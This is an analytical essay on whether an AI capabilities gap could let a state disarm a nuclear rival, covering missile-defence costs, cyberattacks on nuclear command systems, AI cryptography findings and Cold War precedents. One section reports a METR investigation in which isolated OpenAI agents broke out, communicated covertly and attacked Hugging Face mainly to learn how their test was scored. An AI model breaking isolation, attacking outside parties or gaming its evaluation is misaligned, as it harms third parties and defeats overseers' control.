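The cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends. The physicists' panel puts it at about 1,000 to 1 for interceptors in space. North Korea could add an ICBM to a salvo for about $20 million, and the United States would have to spend about $20 billion to counter it.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who blogs as pimpale, argues that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they target by automating design, systems integration and regulatory paperwork. In the article's example, a missile costs $1 million, and defence loses if an interceptor costs $10 million but wins if it costs $100,000. That would take a hundredfold saving, but the article predicts only a tenfold one,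 which would make interceptors and missiles equally expensive.

Pimpale's evidence comes from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Both categories are mostly cognitive work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes to producing what they sell, which combines engineering with welding, assembly and materials.

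If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. If it also halved the production cost, the factor would be about four to six, and a tenfold saving would require cutting the production cost by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale points out that the price of purchased parts also includes design work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold saving is possible, but at the optimistic end of what the accounts support.

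The accounts may also be a poor guide to the costs of mass production. Rocket Lab and Firefly spread their research costs over few launches. A factory making 100,000 identical interceptors would have a low design cost per unit, so AI would save less on each one. Mass production would make interceptors much cheaper with or without AI, and most of the remaining cost would be physical.

Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which is unlikely if the rival is only months behind in AI. Suppose AI cuts the price of the interceptor from $10 million to $1 million and halves the price of the missile to $500,000. The defender would still spend two dollars for every dollar the rival spends. Balloon decoys are already cheap, and the rival has paid for its existing missiles.

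In a longer essay, Pimpale estimates that the leading state could put 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. Half of that is for launch, at one tonne per interceptor and $100 a kilogram, a price that assumes fully reusable rockets. The other half is for the interceptors, at $100,000 each, which Pimpale calls a guess. The table shows how the total changes with those two prices. Its $1.3 million interceptor is the cheapest in Stein and colleagues' range, and $4,200 a kilogram is their figure for a commercial launch in 2026.

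| Launch price per kilogram | Price of each interceptor | Cost of 100,000 in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100,000 | $20 billion |
| $100 | $1.3 million | $140 billion |
| $4,200 | $100,000 | $430 billion |
| $4,200 | $1.3 million | $550 billion |

Even at the lowest prices, the cost-exchange ratio would still favour the attacker. Pimpale assumes that each extra missile in a salvo requires 10,000 more interceptors. At $200,000 each, including launch, these would cost $2 billion, or 100 times the price of a $20 million missile. With the panel's figure of 1,600 interceptors, the ratio would still be 16 to 1. The low prices would, however, make a large constellation affordable against a small number of missiles.

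At 100 tonnes per flight, launching 100,000 interceptors would take 1,000 flights, or nearly one a day for three years. Replacing a fifth of them each year would take another 200 flights a year. Pimpale expects construction to take three to five years, while the panel thinks a much smaller system would take a decade or more to design and build. Either way, a rival would have years of warning, since nobody could hide such a constellation.

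### Defence against a weakened retaliation

Even a missile defence that is nearly useless against a full attack can make a first strike more tempting, because it is far more useful once the attacker has destroyed most of its rival's weapons. Against an intact force of 600 warheads, the 44 American interceptors could cover only 11, or less than 2 per cent. If a first strike left six warheads, the operators could fire seven interceptors at each and would have about a 98 per cent chance of stopping all six, assuming independent failures and no decoys.

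A first strike that missed one British submarine could leave 40 warheads. Against these, 44 interceptors would allow only about one shot at each warhead, and about 18 warheads would get through on average.

A large constellation might do better. Pimpale says a submarine can fire about one missile a minute, and new interceptors move into place about every 200 seconds, so the defence would face about four missiles at a time. By the panel's figures for solid-fuel missiles, stopping them would take 6,400 interceptors, or 14,400 if the defence has 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. If a Chinese submarine could fire all 12 of its missiles within 200 seconds, it would take about 19,000 or 43,000. These figures assume that one interceptor is fired at each missile and that launches come from no further north than North Korea, so stopping a Russian submarine in the Barents Sea would take more. A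 constellation of 100,000 is thus a plausible size for stopping one missed submarine, but its price and how soon anyone could build it are more doubtful.

For the missiles that get past this layer, Pimpale proposes hundreds of ground-based interceptors at about $3 million each, down from $70 million today, with tens of kill vehicles on each. Pimpale thinks they could stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each. If there were 300 interceptors with 20 kill vehicles each, and each target required four vehicles, they could engage 1,500 objects. The 320 warheads, with four decoys each, would make 1,600.

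The plan therefore depends on telling warheads from decoys. Pimpale suggests using lasers, because a strong pulse would push a light balloon off course but barely move a warhead. This takes less power than destroying a missile, which the panel does not expect lasers to be able to do within 15 years. AI could also look for small differences in how objects move and reflect light. But as with disguised launchers, the attacker would have little data on its rival's best decoys before a war.

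### Delivery without ballistic missiles

A rival could attack with cruise missiles, which fly low rather than through space. In 2021 the CBO doubted that a nationwide defence against them was feasible, according to the Arms Control Association's *CBO Projects Skyrocketing Missile Defense Costs*. Pimpale considers them a minor threat after a first strike, because ordinary air defences can shoot them down and few of the aircraft and submarines that carry them would survive. An exception is the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile still in development, which Russia could launch from deep inside its territory.

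Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that it says can travel at up to 100 knots. Space-based interceptors cannot hit it. Pimpale doubts Russia's claims and notes that Poseidon can only threaten coasts, where a defender could place active sonar and torpedoes. But every coastal city would need that protection, and a rival could instead fire short-range missiles from ships offshore.

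A state could even smuggle a weapon into an enemy's territory before a war, leaving nothing to intercept. That would be a dangerous way to keep a deterrent, because the government would have less control over the weapon and its discovery could start a war. But a state that feared losing all its missiles might still consider it, and the attacker could not rule it out by watching launch sites.

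## What AI's record in hacking shows about nuclear command systems

Software is the strongest challenge to the claim that disarming a nuclear power would take years. The claim rests on the years needed to build interceptors, satellites and undersea sensors, and a rival can watch much of that work. Software needs no shipyards or rocket launches, and its owner can copy it to thousands of computers in a day. If AI does two years of purely cognitive work ten times faster, the work takes about ten weeks, and a rival may see no sign of it.

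An attacker could use such software to interfere with a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It could also find launchers and submarines that its analysts had missed in intelligence it already has. Unlike hacking a command network, analysing old satellite pictures leaves no traces that a defender might discover.

### How states protect the order to launch

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that American NC3 consists of more than 150 systems. Infrared satellites detect the heat of missile launches, radars track the missiles, and other sensors detect nuclear explosions. Fixed and mobile command centres pass the president's orders to the forces. An attacker that disrupted only the warning sensors could stop a state from launching before the attack landed, but the state could still retaliate with whatever forces survived. To prevent retaliation too, the attacker would have to keep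 orders from reaching those forces.

Some of the protection is physical. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, so better intelligence about their location would not help an attacker destroy them. Other command posts are aircraft. Because of the Earth's curvature, a ground radar cannot detect an aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres from more than about 410 kilometres away. AI might make airborne posts easier to track, but the attacker would still need sensors nearby or in orbit.

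States also use many separate links, and Winter-Levy says these run on different frequencies and, where they are digital at all, different software. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of blocking each of ten independent links, it would have only a 60 per cent chance of blocking all ten. A flaw common to every link would remove that protection. AI might be good at finding such flaws, so the variety of links matters more than their number.

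Some arrangements allow retaliation without any order from the capital. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an instruction to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the national leadership. Against either country, cutting communications could bring on the retaliation the attacker wanted to prevent.

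### Published evidence of weakness

Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, argues in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) that modernisation could make NC3 easier to attack, because each new function adds software and more software usually means more flaws. He also warns that the United States uses some of the same systems for nuclear and conventional operations. A rival that broke into a shared system to gain an edge in a conventional war might seem to be preparing a nuclear strike.

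In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that military testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems they tested during development between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. The GAO did not say publicly which weapons were tested. Its *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the agency responsible for American warheads had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risk, including for the electronics in the weapons. Even a weapon without a network connection could be compromised, since someone could introduce a flaw during manufacture or maintenance.

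Old equipment can be harder to reach from outside but is also harder to maintain. Until 2019, a system that helped coordinate American nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks. In October 2010, a single equipment fault cut launch crews in Wyoming off from 50 missiles, a ninth of the country's silo missiles at the time, for about 45 minutes. The Air Force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft, a backup that limits the damage from such a fault.

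None of this shows that an outsider could disable the command system of a whole nuclear force. The testers had permission to attack, and most of the systems they examined were not part of NC3. Much less is public about the Russian and Chinese networks that an American attacker would face.

### What AI systems did in 2026

Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws without human help. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, a think-tank analysis that also cites an independent assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute, concludes that such work is becoming cheaper, faster and less dependent on scarce experts. Anthropic's models found several serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Anyone can read Firefox's source code and run a copy of it, so an attacker can practise without alerting anybody. But a state attacking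 a nuclear command system would probably have neither the system's code nor the equipment it runs on.

The most detailed account of AI agents attacking a real organisation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit known software flaws. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began communicating through a shared internal service, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three days later, about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

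METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents reached some milestones together that none could have reached alone. Their breakout is a reason for caution about any claim that a network is isolated. OpenAI had overlooked a service that the agents needed for routine work, and a nuclear network might have a similar gap. But the agents started inside OpenAI's systems with permission to run programs, and their target was a commercial platform that accepts connections from the public. They could also try thousands of things and learn from the failures, whereas a single failure inside a nuclear network could alert its owner.

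AI has also made progress against encryption. In July, Anthropic described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected a system in use. On 30 November the company published an attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, even 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the American standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but for now it targets a mathematical problem, not a working network.

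In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken this encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the findings affect RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

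Officials called for urgent upgrades but played down the immediate danger. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies said on 2 December that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to newer encryption and to find and remove certain older methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that these methods are not approved for those networks. The order to remove them suggests that some operators may be using them anyway.

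Even a complete break of RSA would not by itself disable NC3. RSA and elliptic-curve methods mainly let computers that share no secret key agree on one over an open network, or check each other's signatures. A military can instead deliver secret keys by hand in advance. Breaking encryption might let an attacker read or forge messages, but it would not stop a genuine order from arriving over another link.

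### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Winter-Levy's main objection to relying on a cyberattack is that the attacker cannot test it on the real target. A trial run against a rival's NC3 might look like the start of a first strike. The attacker has to practise on a model of the network instead, and that model can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a system the rival works hard to keep secret.

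The Hugging Face incident is a small example of how skilled agents can be wrong about a system they cannot see into. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the test required. But they assumed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they spent days looking for ways around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put the check in place. An attacker could make the opposite mistake about NC3 by missing a safeguard that did exist, and would find out only when the rival launched its missiles.

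Stuxnet is the best evidence on the other side. This malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached an isolated Iranian uranium plant and damaged about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested it on centrifuges of the same type. So a state can get malware across an air gap and rehearse the attack on a replica. But Stuxnet did its damage over months and left most of the plant's centrifuges intact. That was enough to delay Iran's programme, whereas an attack on NC3 would have to work everywhere within minutes.

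An attacker can also lose access to a network. The attacker usually has to break in long before a war and stay hidden, and in that time the defender may fix the flaw the attacker relies on in a routine update, without knowing that anyone was using it. AI could help find another flaw faster, but a leader would still need to know on the day of the attack that the access worked, and checking would risk exposing it.

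An attacker could plan a strike that would succeed without the cyberattack. But the attacker would then still have to build the satellites, sensors and interceptors, so the cyberattack would save little time. The cyberattack shortens the breakout time only if it replaces some of that hardware, in which case the attacker has to rely on it working.

### Whether a delay would be enough

A cyberattack might be valuable even if it only slowed the rival down. Winter-Levy accepts that a delay could give an attacker time to find submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but expects flaws found by AI to be useful for confusing it, delaying it or making its operators doubt it.

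In the earlier formula for how many warheads get through, permanently blocking launch orders raises c, the fraction of surviving weapons that never fire. Delaying the orders instead raises d, the fraction of weapons that the attacker destroys before they can fire. The value of a delay therefore depends on how much the attacker can destroy in the time gained.

| Victim's forces | How long a delay would make a large difference | Why |
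|---|---|---|
| Silos | About 6 to 14 minutes | Leaders would lose the time they have to launch before warheads land |
| Mobile launchers on the road | Several hours | The attacker could search and strike repeatedly |
| SSBNs at sea | Weeks or months | One sweep of a patrol area takes about 63 days |

The figures for silos use the earlier estimates of decision time for China and the United States. Launchers still in garrison would be just as exposed as the silos. Suppose an attacker could find and destroy half of the remaining launchers on the road every hour. Forty launchers would fall to five after three hours and to fewer than one, on average, after six. But an attacker whose satellites could not find the launchers would gain nothing from the extra hours.

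A short delay would barely help an attacker against submarines. In Stefanick's example of ten attack submarines searching a bastion, the chance of finding a given SSBN is about 1.6 per cent with one extra day and about 11 per cent with a week, so the attacker would have to be following the submarines already.

The most dangerous combination may therefore be one that needs little new hardware. The United States already has accurate warheads and attack submarines. If a cyberattack could delay China's response by ten minutes during a calm period, while US submarines followed the few Chinese SSBNs at sea, the United States would not need thousands of interceptors to deal with the silos. How soon it could try this would depend on how many submarines it could move into position unnoticed and how confident it was in an untested cyberattack, not on how fast it could build ships or rockets.

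The timing would also have to be precise. If communications failed an hour too early, the rival might take that as a warning, put its forces on alert and send its launchers out of their garrisons. If they failed ten minutes too late, the missiles might already have been launched. Interference with warning sensors could produce a false alarm and provoke a launch. And if the rival found the intrusion in peacetime, Winter-Levy says, the discovery could set off an escalating crisis.

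### More from the intelligence a state already has

Better intelligence analysis avoids several of these problems. An attacker can test software on old satellite images and check the results against later ones without entering the rival's networks. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably has more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. It also has many pictures of mobile launchers, some from parades in Beijing, that it can use to train software. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran.

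Such an archive is most useful for learning a rival's habits. Suppose launcher crews have 200 hiding places, and software searching ten years of images finds that they use the same 20 for 90 per cent of the time. The attacker can find most of the launchers by watching 20 places instead of 200. But on average, ten out of every 100 launchers would still be elsewhere, and the attacker would need current images to know which of the 20 places were occupied. Software alone therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the need for new collection.

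Advances in breaking encryption could add to the archive. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new encryption won't protect messages already recorded. Old messages would rarely give a launcher's current position, but they might reveal routes, procedures or the layout of a tunnel. Launch orders probably have the best protection a state can provide, but the emails of a company that builds missile garages may have much less.

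The cryptography findings also suggest how long a software advance can stay hidden. VandeHei reports that the companies and the government had been discussing them since the summer and kept them secret for months. Officials worried that China might steal the work. A state could presumably hide a better way of finding launchers for at least as long, since it would have no need to warn the public.

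However, two companies made the cryptographic discoveries separately, which suggests that a rival with similar models could make them too. China could likewise run image-analysis software on pictures of its own forces and see which habits gave them away, without learning what the United States had done. It would lack the secret American data, but it would know where its launchers had been, which makes the test easier. If China's AI is seven months behind and its forces need another six months to change their habits, they would be exposed for about 13 months. The exposure would last much longer if the AI gap were growing, or if nobody in China thought to look.

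### Defenders with the same AI

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, and they have the advantage of access to the real system. They can read its code, attack it repeatedly and fix what they find. BISI describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits so that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Cisco could use Mythos defensively. Scharre and Depp write that the Pentagon is bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear uses of AI are not currently among its priorities.

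Finding a flaw is often quicker than removing it. After the cryptography findings, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the planned replacement of their own vulnerable encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. An executive order from June 2026 gives American agencies until 2030 or 2031 to upgrade their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. The NSA warns that some equipment may need new hardware. An organisation can apparently respond in under a year if it treats the matter as urgent, but a government following its normal timetable could take nine years.

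A nuclear power can still disconnect a suspect system, add a simple radio link or put more submarines to sea before completing a full upgrade. These measures may be inconvenient or raise the risk of an accident, but it can take them without finding every flaw. It would first have to suspect that something is wrong, however, and a state that trusted its network might not.

### What remains secret

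Nobody outside government knows whether a state already has hidden access to another's NC3. The lack of any known attack is weak evidence that none is possible, because an intruder would hide its success and a victim might never notice or admit it. Outsiders also cannot tell from released models how capable the best AI is. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

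Even an attack on real missiles can leave its results in doubt. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014. Many of its missiles then failed in flight tests. Observers disagreed about whether sabotage or bad engineering was to blame, and the public evidence is not enough to decide. North Korea later tested missiles that could reach the United States.

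## Past advantages over nuclear rivals and how long they lasted

The United States had a large nuclear lead over the Soviet Union for about 18 years after 1945, and from the 1960s to the early 1980s it could often follow Soviet submarines at sea. It never tried to disarm the Soviet Union. More recently, air forces have hunted mobile missile launchers in Iraq and Iran. These hunts are the closest anyone has come to testing part of a disarming strike in war.

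### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The historian Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the test came 20 months later than the Soviet government had planned but several years earlier than the CIA thought probable.

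The officers planning to use the bomb did not expect it to be decisive. In May 1949 a committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan the Joint Chiefs approved that December assumed that the Western allies could not hold Western Europe and would have to fight their way back, as they had in 1944. The Soviet army therefore deterred an attack even before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

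Some Americans wanted to strike first. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against a strong American ideal of never attacking first.

The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union more compliant either. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped the Soviets would be more willing to compromise. But Stalin had decided to be stubborn because he feared that concessions would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

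### Superiority and the Berlin crisis of 1961

The American lead in nuclear weapons grew after the monopoly ended. Holloway gives the American stockpile as 369 weapons in 1950 and more than 27,000 in 1962, when the Soviet Union had about 3,300. That year the United States also had 203 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 36, many more long-range bombers, and bases close to Soviet territory.

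After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many American officials feared a "missile gap", believing that the United States was behind. The scare ended only in 1961, when satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. President Eisenhower had doubted the gap all along, but he had already rejected preventive war on moral and political grounds.

As far as is known, the United States came closest to planning a disarming strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened Western access to the city. The existing war plan, SIOP-62, used about 3,400 weapons and would have killed 54 per cent of the Soviet population. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, proposed a smaller surprise raid on 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases and 16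 points at missile sites. The bombers would cross the Soviet border at low altitude in many places at once. Fifty-five would set out, to allow for losing a quarter on the way, and the remaining 41 would hit the 62 most urgent targets, with no more than 15 minutes between the first bomb and the last. The raid might kill 500,000 to a million Soviet citizens.

The timing was plausible if the Soviet Union had no warning. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) cites a report to Kennedy that Soviet crews on routine standby needed up to three hours to launch their missiles. Crews on alert with fuelled missiles needed only 5 to 10 minutes.

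The main problem was that some Soviet weapons might survive. Kaysen assumed that the Soviet Union had at most eight intercontinental missile sites, but American planners could target only four of them at the time. Some bombers might be in the air or at other bases, and missile submarines might be at sea. The planners of SIOP-62 assigned several weapons to many targets, but still expected an average 87 per cent chance that at least one would reach each target. At that rate, Kaysen's raid would have missed about eight of the 62 urgent targets.

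Kaysen estimated that a few megatons on American cities would kill 5 million to 13 million people. The Soviet long-range force could carry about 1,640 megatons, so destroying 99 per cent of it would still have left about 16 megatons. Kaysen reported that military planners widely believed the Soviet Union would manage to launch some weapons whatever the United States did. He thought a small raid had a fair chance of substantial success, but he also hoped that the threat of further attacks would persuade Khrushchev not to use his remaining weapons.

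The military did not adopt the plan. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended SIOP-62, and Burr concludes that this left Kennedy with no alternative to a massive attack. Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers, also doubted the new intelligence that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads. In the end the government publicized its superiority rather than attacking. In a speech in October 1961, a senior defence official said that American forces could destroy the Soviet Union even after absorbing an attack. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline on Berlin a few days earlier.

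### When the superiority ended

The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes a secret committee's yearly calculations for the US president of how a nuclear war would turn out. In 1962 the committee still found that the balance after a war would favour the United States. In 1963 it found that neither country could avoid very severe damage, even if the United States struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

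The change was less sudden than it looks. Both reports covered hypothetical wars in the mid-1960s, so their different conclusions probably reflect changes in the committee's estimates and assumptions as well as in the Soviet force. The earlier reports also defined success generously. In the war described in the 1958 report, the United States came out ahead despite losing 50 million people. If superiority means the ability to carry out a disarming strike, the United States may have lost it before 1963.

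In The American Prospect (1994), James Galbraith argued that the US military had wanted to strike in late 1963, near the peak of its advantage. The National Security Archive disputes this because the 1961 briefing he relied on examined a Soviet surprise attack, and a different part of the government wrote the war plans.

In May 1962, before his long-range force had caught up, Khrushchev decided to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, where they could reach the United States. Holloway thinks he did this mainly to strengthen the Soviet strategic position, though he also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. The missiles would have closed the gap quickly and cheaply, but the attempt to put them there nearly caused a nuclear war. A state that falls behind in AI could be tempted by similar shortcuts.

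### Tracking Soviet submarines

In the 1950s the US Navy began laying arrays of microphones on the seabed, a network called SOSUS. The arrays picked out the steady tones made by a submarine's propellers and machinery, sometimes across a whole ocean. In 1961 they tracked one of America's own missile submarines from the East Coast to Britain. In July 1962 an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine as it passed between Greenland and Britain. Aircraft and attack submarines then used these detections to locate the boat more precisely.

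The system had gaps. In October 1962, five Soviet submarines sailed from the Arctic towards Cuba, and the US Navy did not detect them until they met American ships in the Caribbean.

Geography helped the Americans too. The Yankee-class submarines that the Soviet Union deployed from 1968 had short-range missiles, so they had to cross the American listening barriers to threaten most of the United States. The attack submarine USS *Batfish* trailed one of them in 1978, according to the Submarine Force Museum.

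Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence against submarines and mobile missiles was much better than most experts believed, and that second-strike forces have therefore been far more vulnerable. Pimpale goes further, writing that in the 1980s the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines. But a mid-1980s American intelligence estimate reportedly suggested that each country would need a technological breakthrough to find the other's missile submarines at sea.

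In *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) praises Long and Green's research but expects critics to object to how often they write "could have", "likely" or "suggestive". The strongest evidence concerns noisy submarines in the 1960s and 1970s. It does not show that the United States could have located every submarine on a day of its choosing.

Even perfect tracking of its submarines would not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which also had about 1,400 missile silos by 1983. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes a more limited American plan to threaten Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis or early in a war. American submarines would have hunted the Soviet ones during a war's conventional phase, which might have lasted 30 to 60 days. In most public studies, analysts doubted that this would work, because sound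 travels less far in shallow northern waters and Soviet submarines were becoming quieter.

### How long the Soviet Union took to respond

The Soviet Union changed where its submarines patrolled before it made them quiet. The Delta class, which entered service in 1973, carried missiles with a range of roughly 4,000 miles or more. These boats could hit American targets from the Barents Sea, so they no longer had to cross the SOSUS barriers, and the rest of the Soviet navy could protect them in bastions.

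The Soviets took longer to quiet their submarines. The US Navy had expected quiet Soviet submarines since the early 1960s, but in 1976 it was still surprised by how noisy they were. The Victor III attack submarine, which appeared in 1978, was the first to surprise the Navy by how quiet it was. The Akula, which was nearly as quiet as American boats, followed in the mid-1980s. Soviet missile submarines lagged behind both.

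| Soviet response | Year | Years after SOSUS first detected a Soviet nuclear submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-range missiles that allowed patrols in protected waters | 1973 | 11 |
| First attack submarine with serious quieting | 1978 | 16 |
| Attack submarine nearly as quiet as American ones | mid-1980s | about 23 |

Those intervals partly reflect how little the Soviet Union knew. The Americans hid what SOSUS could do, for instance by tracking Soviet submarines only with passive sonar. In the late 1960s an American naval communications specialist, John Walker, began selling secrets to Moscow, including details of SOSUS and submarine operations. The Soviet move to protected waters came about five years later, and the first quiet Soviet submarine about ten years after Walker began.

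Once the Soviet Union knew its submarines were noisy, it still had to build quieter ones. Robert Morse, the US Navy's assistant secretary for research, told Congress in 1965 that there were no real secrets in quieting a submarine. The work took steady attention to every pump, pipe and mounting. Soviet shipyards had to accept the cost of much stricter quality control, and the Soviet Union also bought precision machine tools from the Japanese company Toshiba to make quieter propellers.

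The Americans were also slow to understand the Soviet response. *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight*, from the research organisation CNA, describes how CNA analysts worked out from Soviet military writings that the Soviet navy would defend bastions rather than attack shipping. The US Navy resisted the idea until secret intercepts confirmed it. A leading state that misreads its rival's countermeasures may think it still has an advantage after losing it.

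### Hunting launchers in Iraq and Iran

In January 1991 an American-led coalition began an air war against Iraq, which fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The coalition controlled the air almost from the start and made about 1,500 strikes on Scud-related targets, mostly fixed sites. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed roughly 20 more. The US Air Force's official study of the war, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Most of the launchers that aircrews reported destroying were probably decoys, tanker lorries or other vehicles.

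Iraq fired about 88 missiles in 43 days. The rate fell from nearly five a day in the first week to about 1.5 a day afterwards, so the hunt for launchers probably made the crews more cautious, even if it destroyed few or none. Pilots saw 42 of the launches, which should have been the easiest cases, but found the launcher well enough to attack it only eight times.

Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025. Its aircraft gained control of the air over western Iran and Tehran within about two days, and drones could watch suspected launch areas for hours. After 12 days the Israeli military claimed to have destroyed about 200 launchers, around half of Iran's stock. No independent count is public, and some launchers may have been trapped in tunnels rather than destroyed, because Israel also bombed the entrances. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles during the war. The daily number fell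 steeply after the first two days, but Iran was still firing on the last morning, when one missile killed four people in Beersheba.

The Iranian case is also a partial test of surprise. Israel attacked in the middle of the night and killed several commanders responsible for retaliation. Iran's first missiles did not arrive until that evening. A delay of that length would also help a nuclear attacker.

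If Israel had kept destroying half of the remaining launchers every 12 days, it would have needed about 80 days to destroy 99 per cent of them and about 130 days to destroy 99.95 per cent, the level an attacker would need for a good chance of destroying all of 100 launchers.

Hunting for days or weeks is different from disarming a nuclear state in other ways too:

- **Launches give away positions.** Pilots in both wars looked for launchers that had just fired. Against a nuclear state, the launch is what the attacker has to prevent.
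- **Partial success is worth having.** Cutting the number of missiles by two-thirds saved lives in Israel and Saudi Arabia, but it would not be enough against a nuclear force.
- **The hunter can try again.** An air force that misses a launcher on Monday can look for it on Tuesday and learn from its mistakes.

Some differences favour a nuclear attacker. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher whose position the attacker knows only to within a kilometre or two. Russia and China also keep most of their launchers in garrison in peacetime, whereas Iraq had scattered its launchers before the war. But Russia and China have far stronger air defences than Iraq or Iran, so an attacker could not expect to fly drones over their launch areas for days.

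If Israel's claim is roughly right, the improvement between 1991 and 2025 was large. It took 34 years and came from better drones, weapons and spying as well as better software. The two results don't form a reliable trend, because the countries, forces and terrain were different.

### How long crash programmes took without AI

Past weapons programmes give a baseline for how quickly a determined government can build something new, either to gain an advantage or to restore a deterrent.

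| Programme | Start | First result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US Army took charge, August 1942 | Test, July 1945 | 2 years 11 months |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Stalin's decree, August 1945 | Test, August 1949 | 4 years |
| American hydrogen bomb | Truman's announcement, January 1950 | Test, November 1952 | 2 years 9 months |
| French atomic bomb | Government decision, December 1954 | Test, February 1960 | 5 years 2 months |
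| Polaris submarine missile | Navy programme, December 1956 | First patrol, November 1960 | 3 years 11 months |
| Minuteman silo missile | Approval, February 1958 | First missiles on alert, October 1962 | 4 years 8 months |

Polaris is the best example of a state quickly strengthening its second strike. The US Navy needed a new solid-fuel missile, a smaller warhead, better navigation and a submarine that could launch the missile under water. It saved time by taking an attack submarine already under construction and adding a section for 16 missiles. A government facing an AI-equipped rival could also try to save time by modifying equipment it already has.

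States often needed years after a successful test to build a usable arsenal. The first American hydrogen device weighed about 80 tonnes and needed a refrigeration plant, so the United States did not test versions that an aircraft could carry until 1954. The Soviet Union had enough plutonium for its second and third bombs by the end of 1949, but took about 13 more years to build a force that convinced Kennedy of a stalemate.

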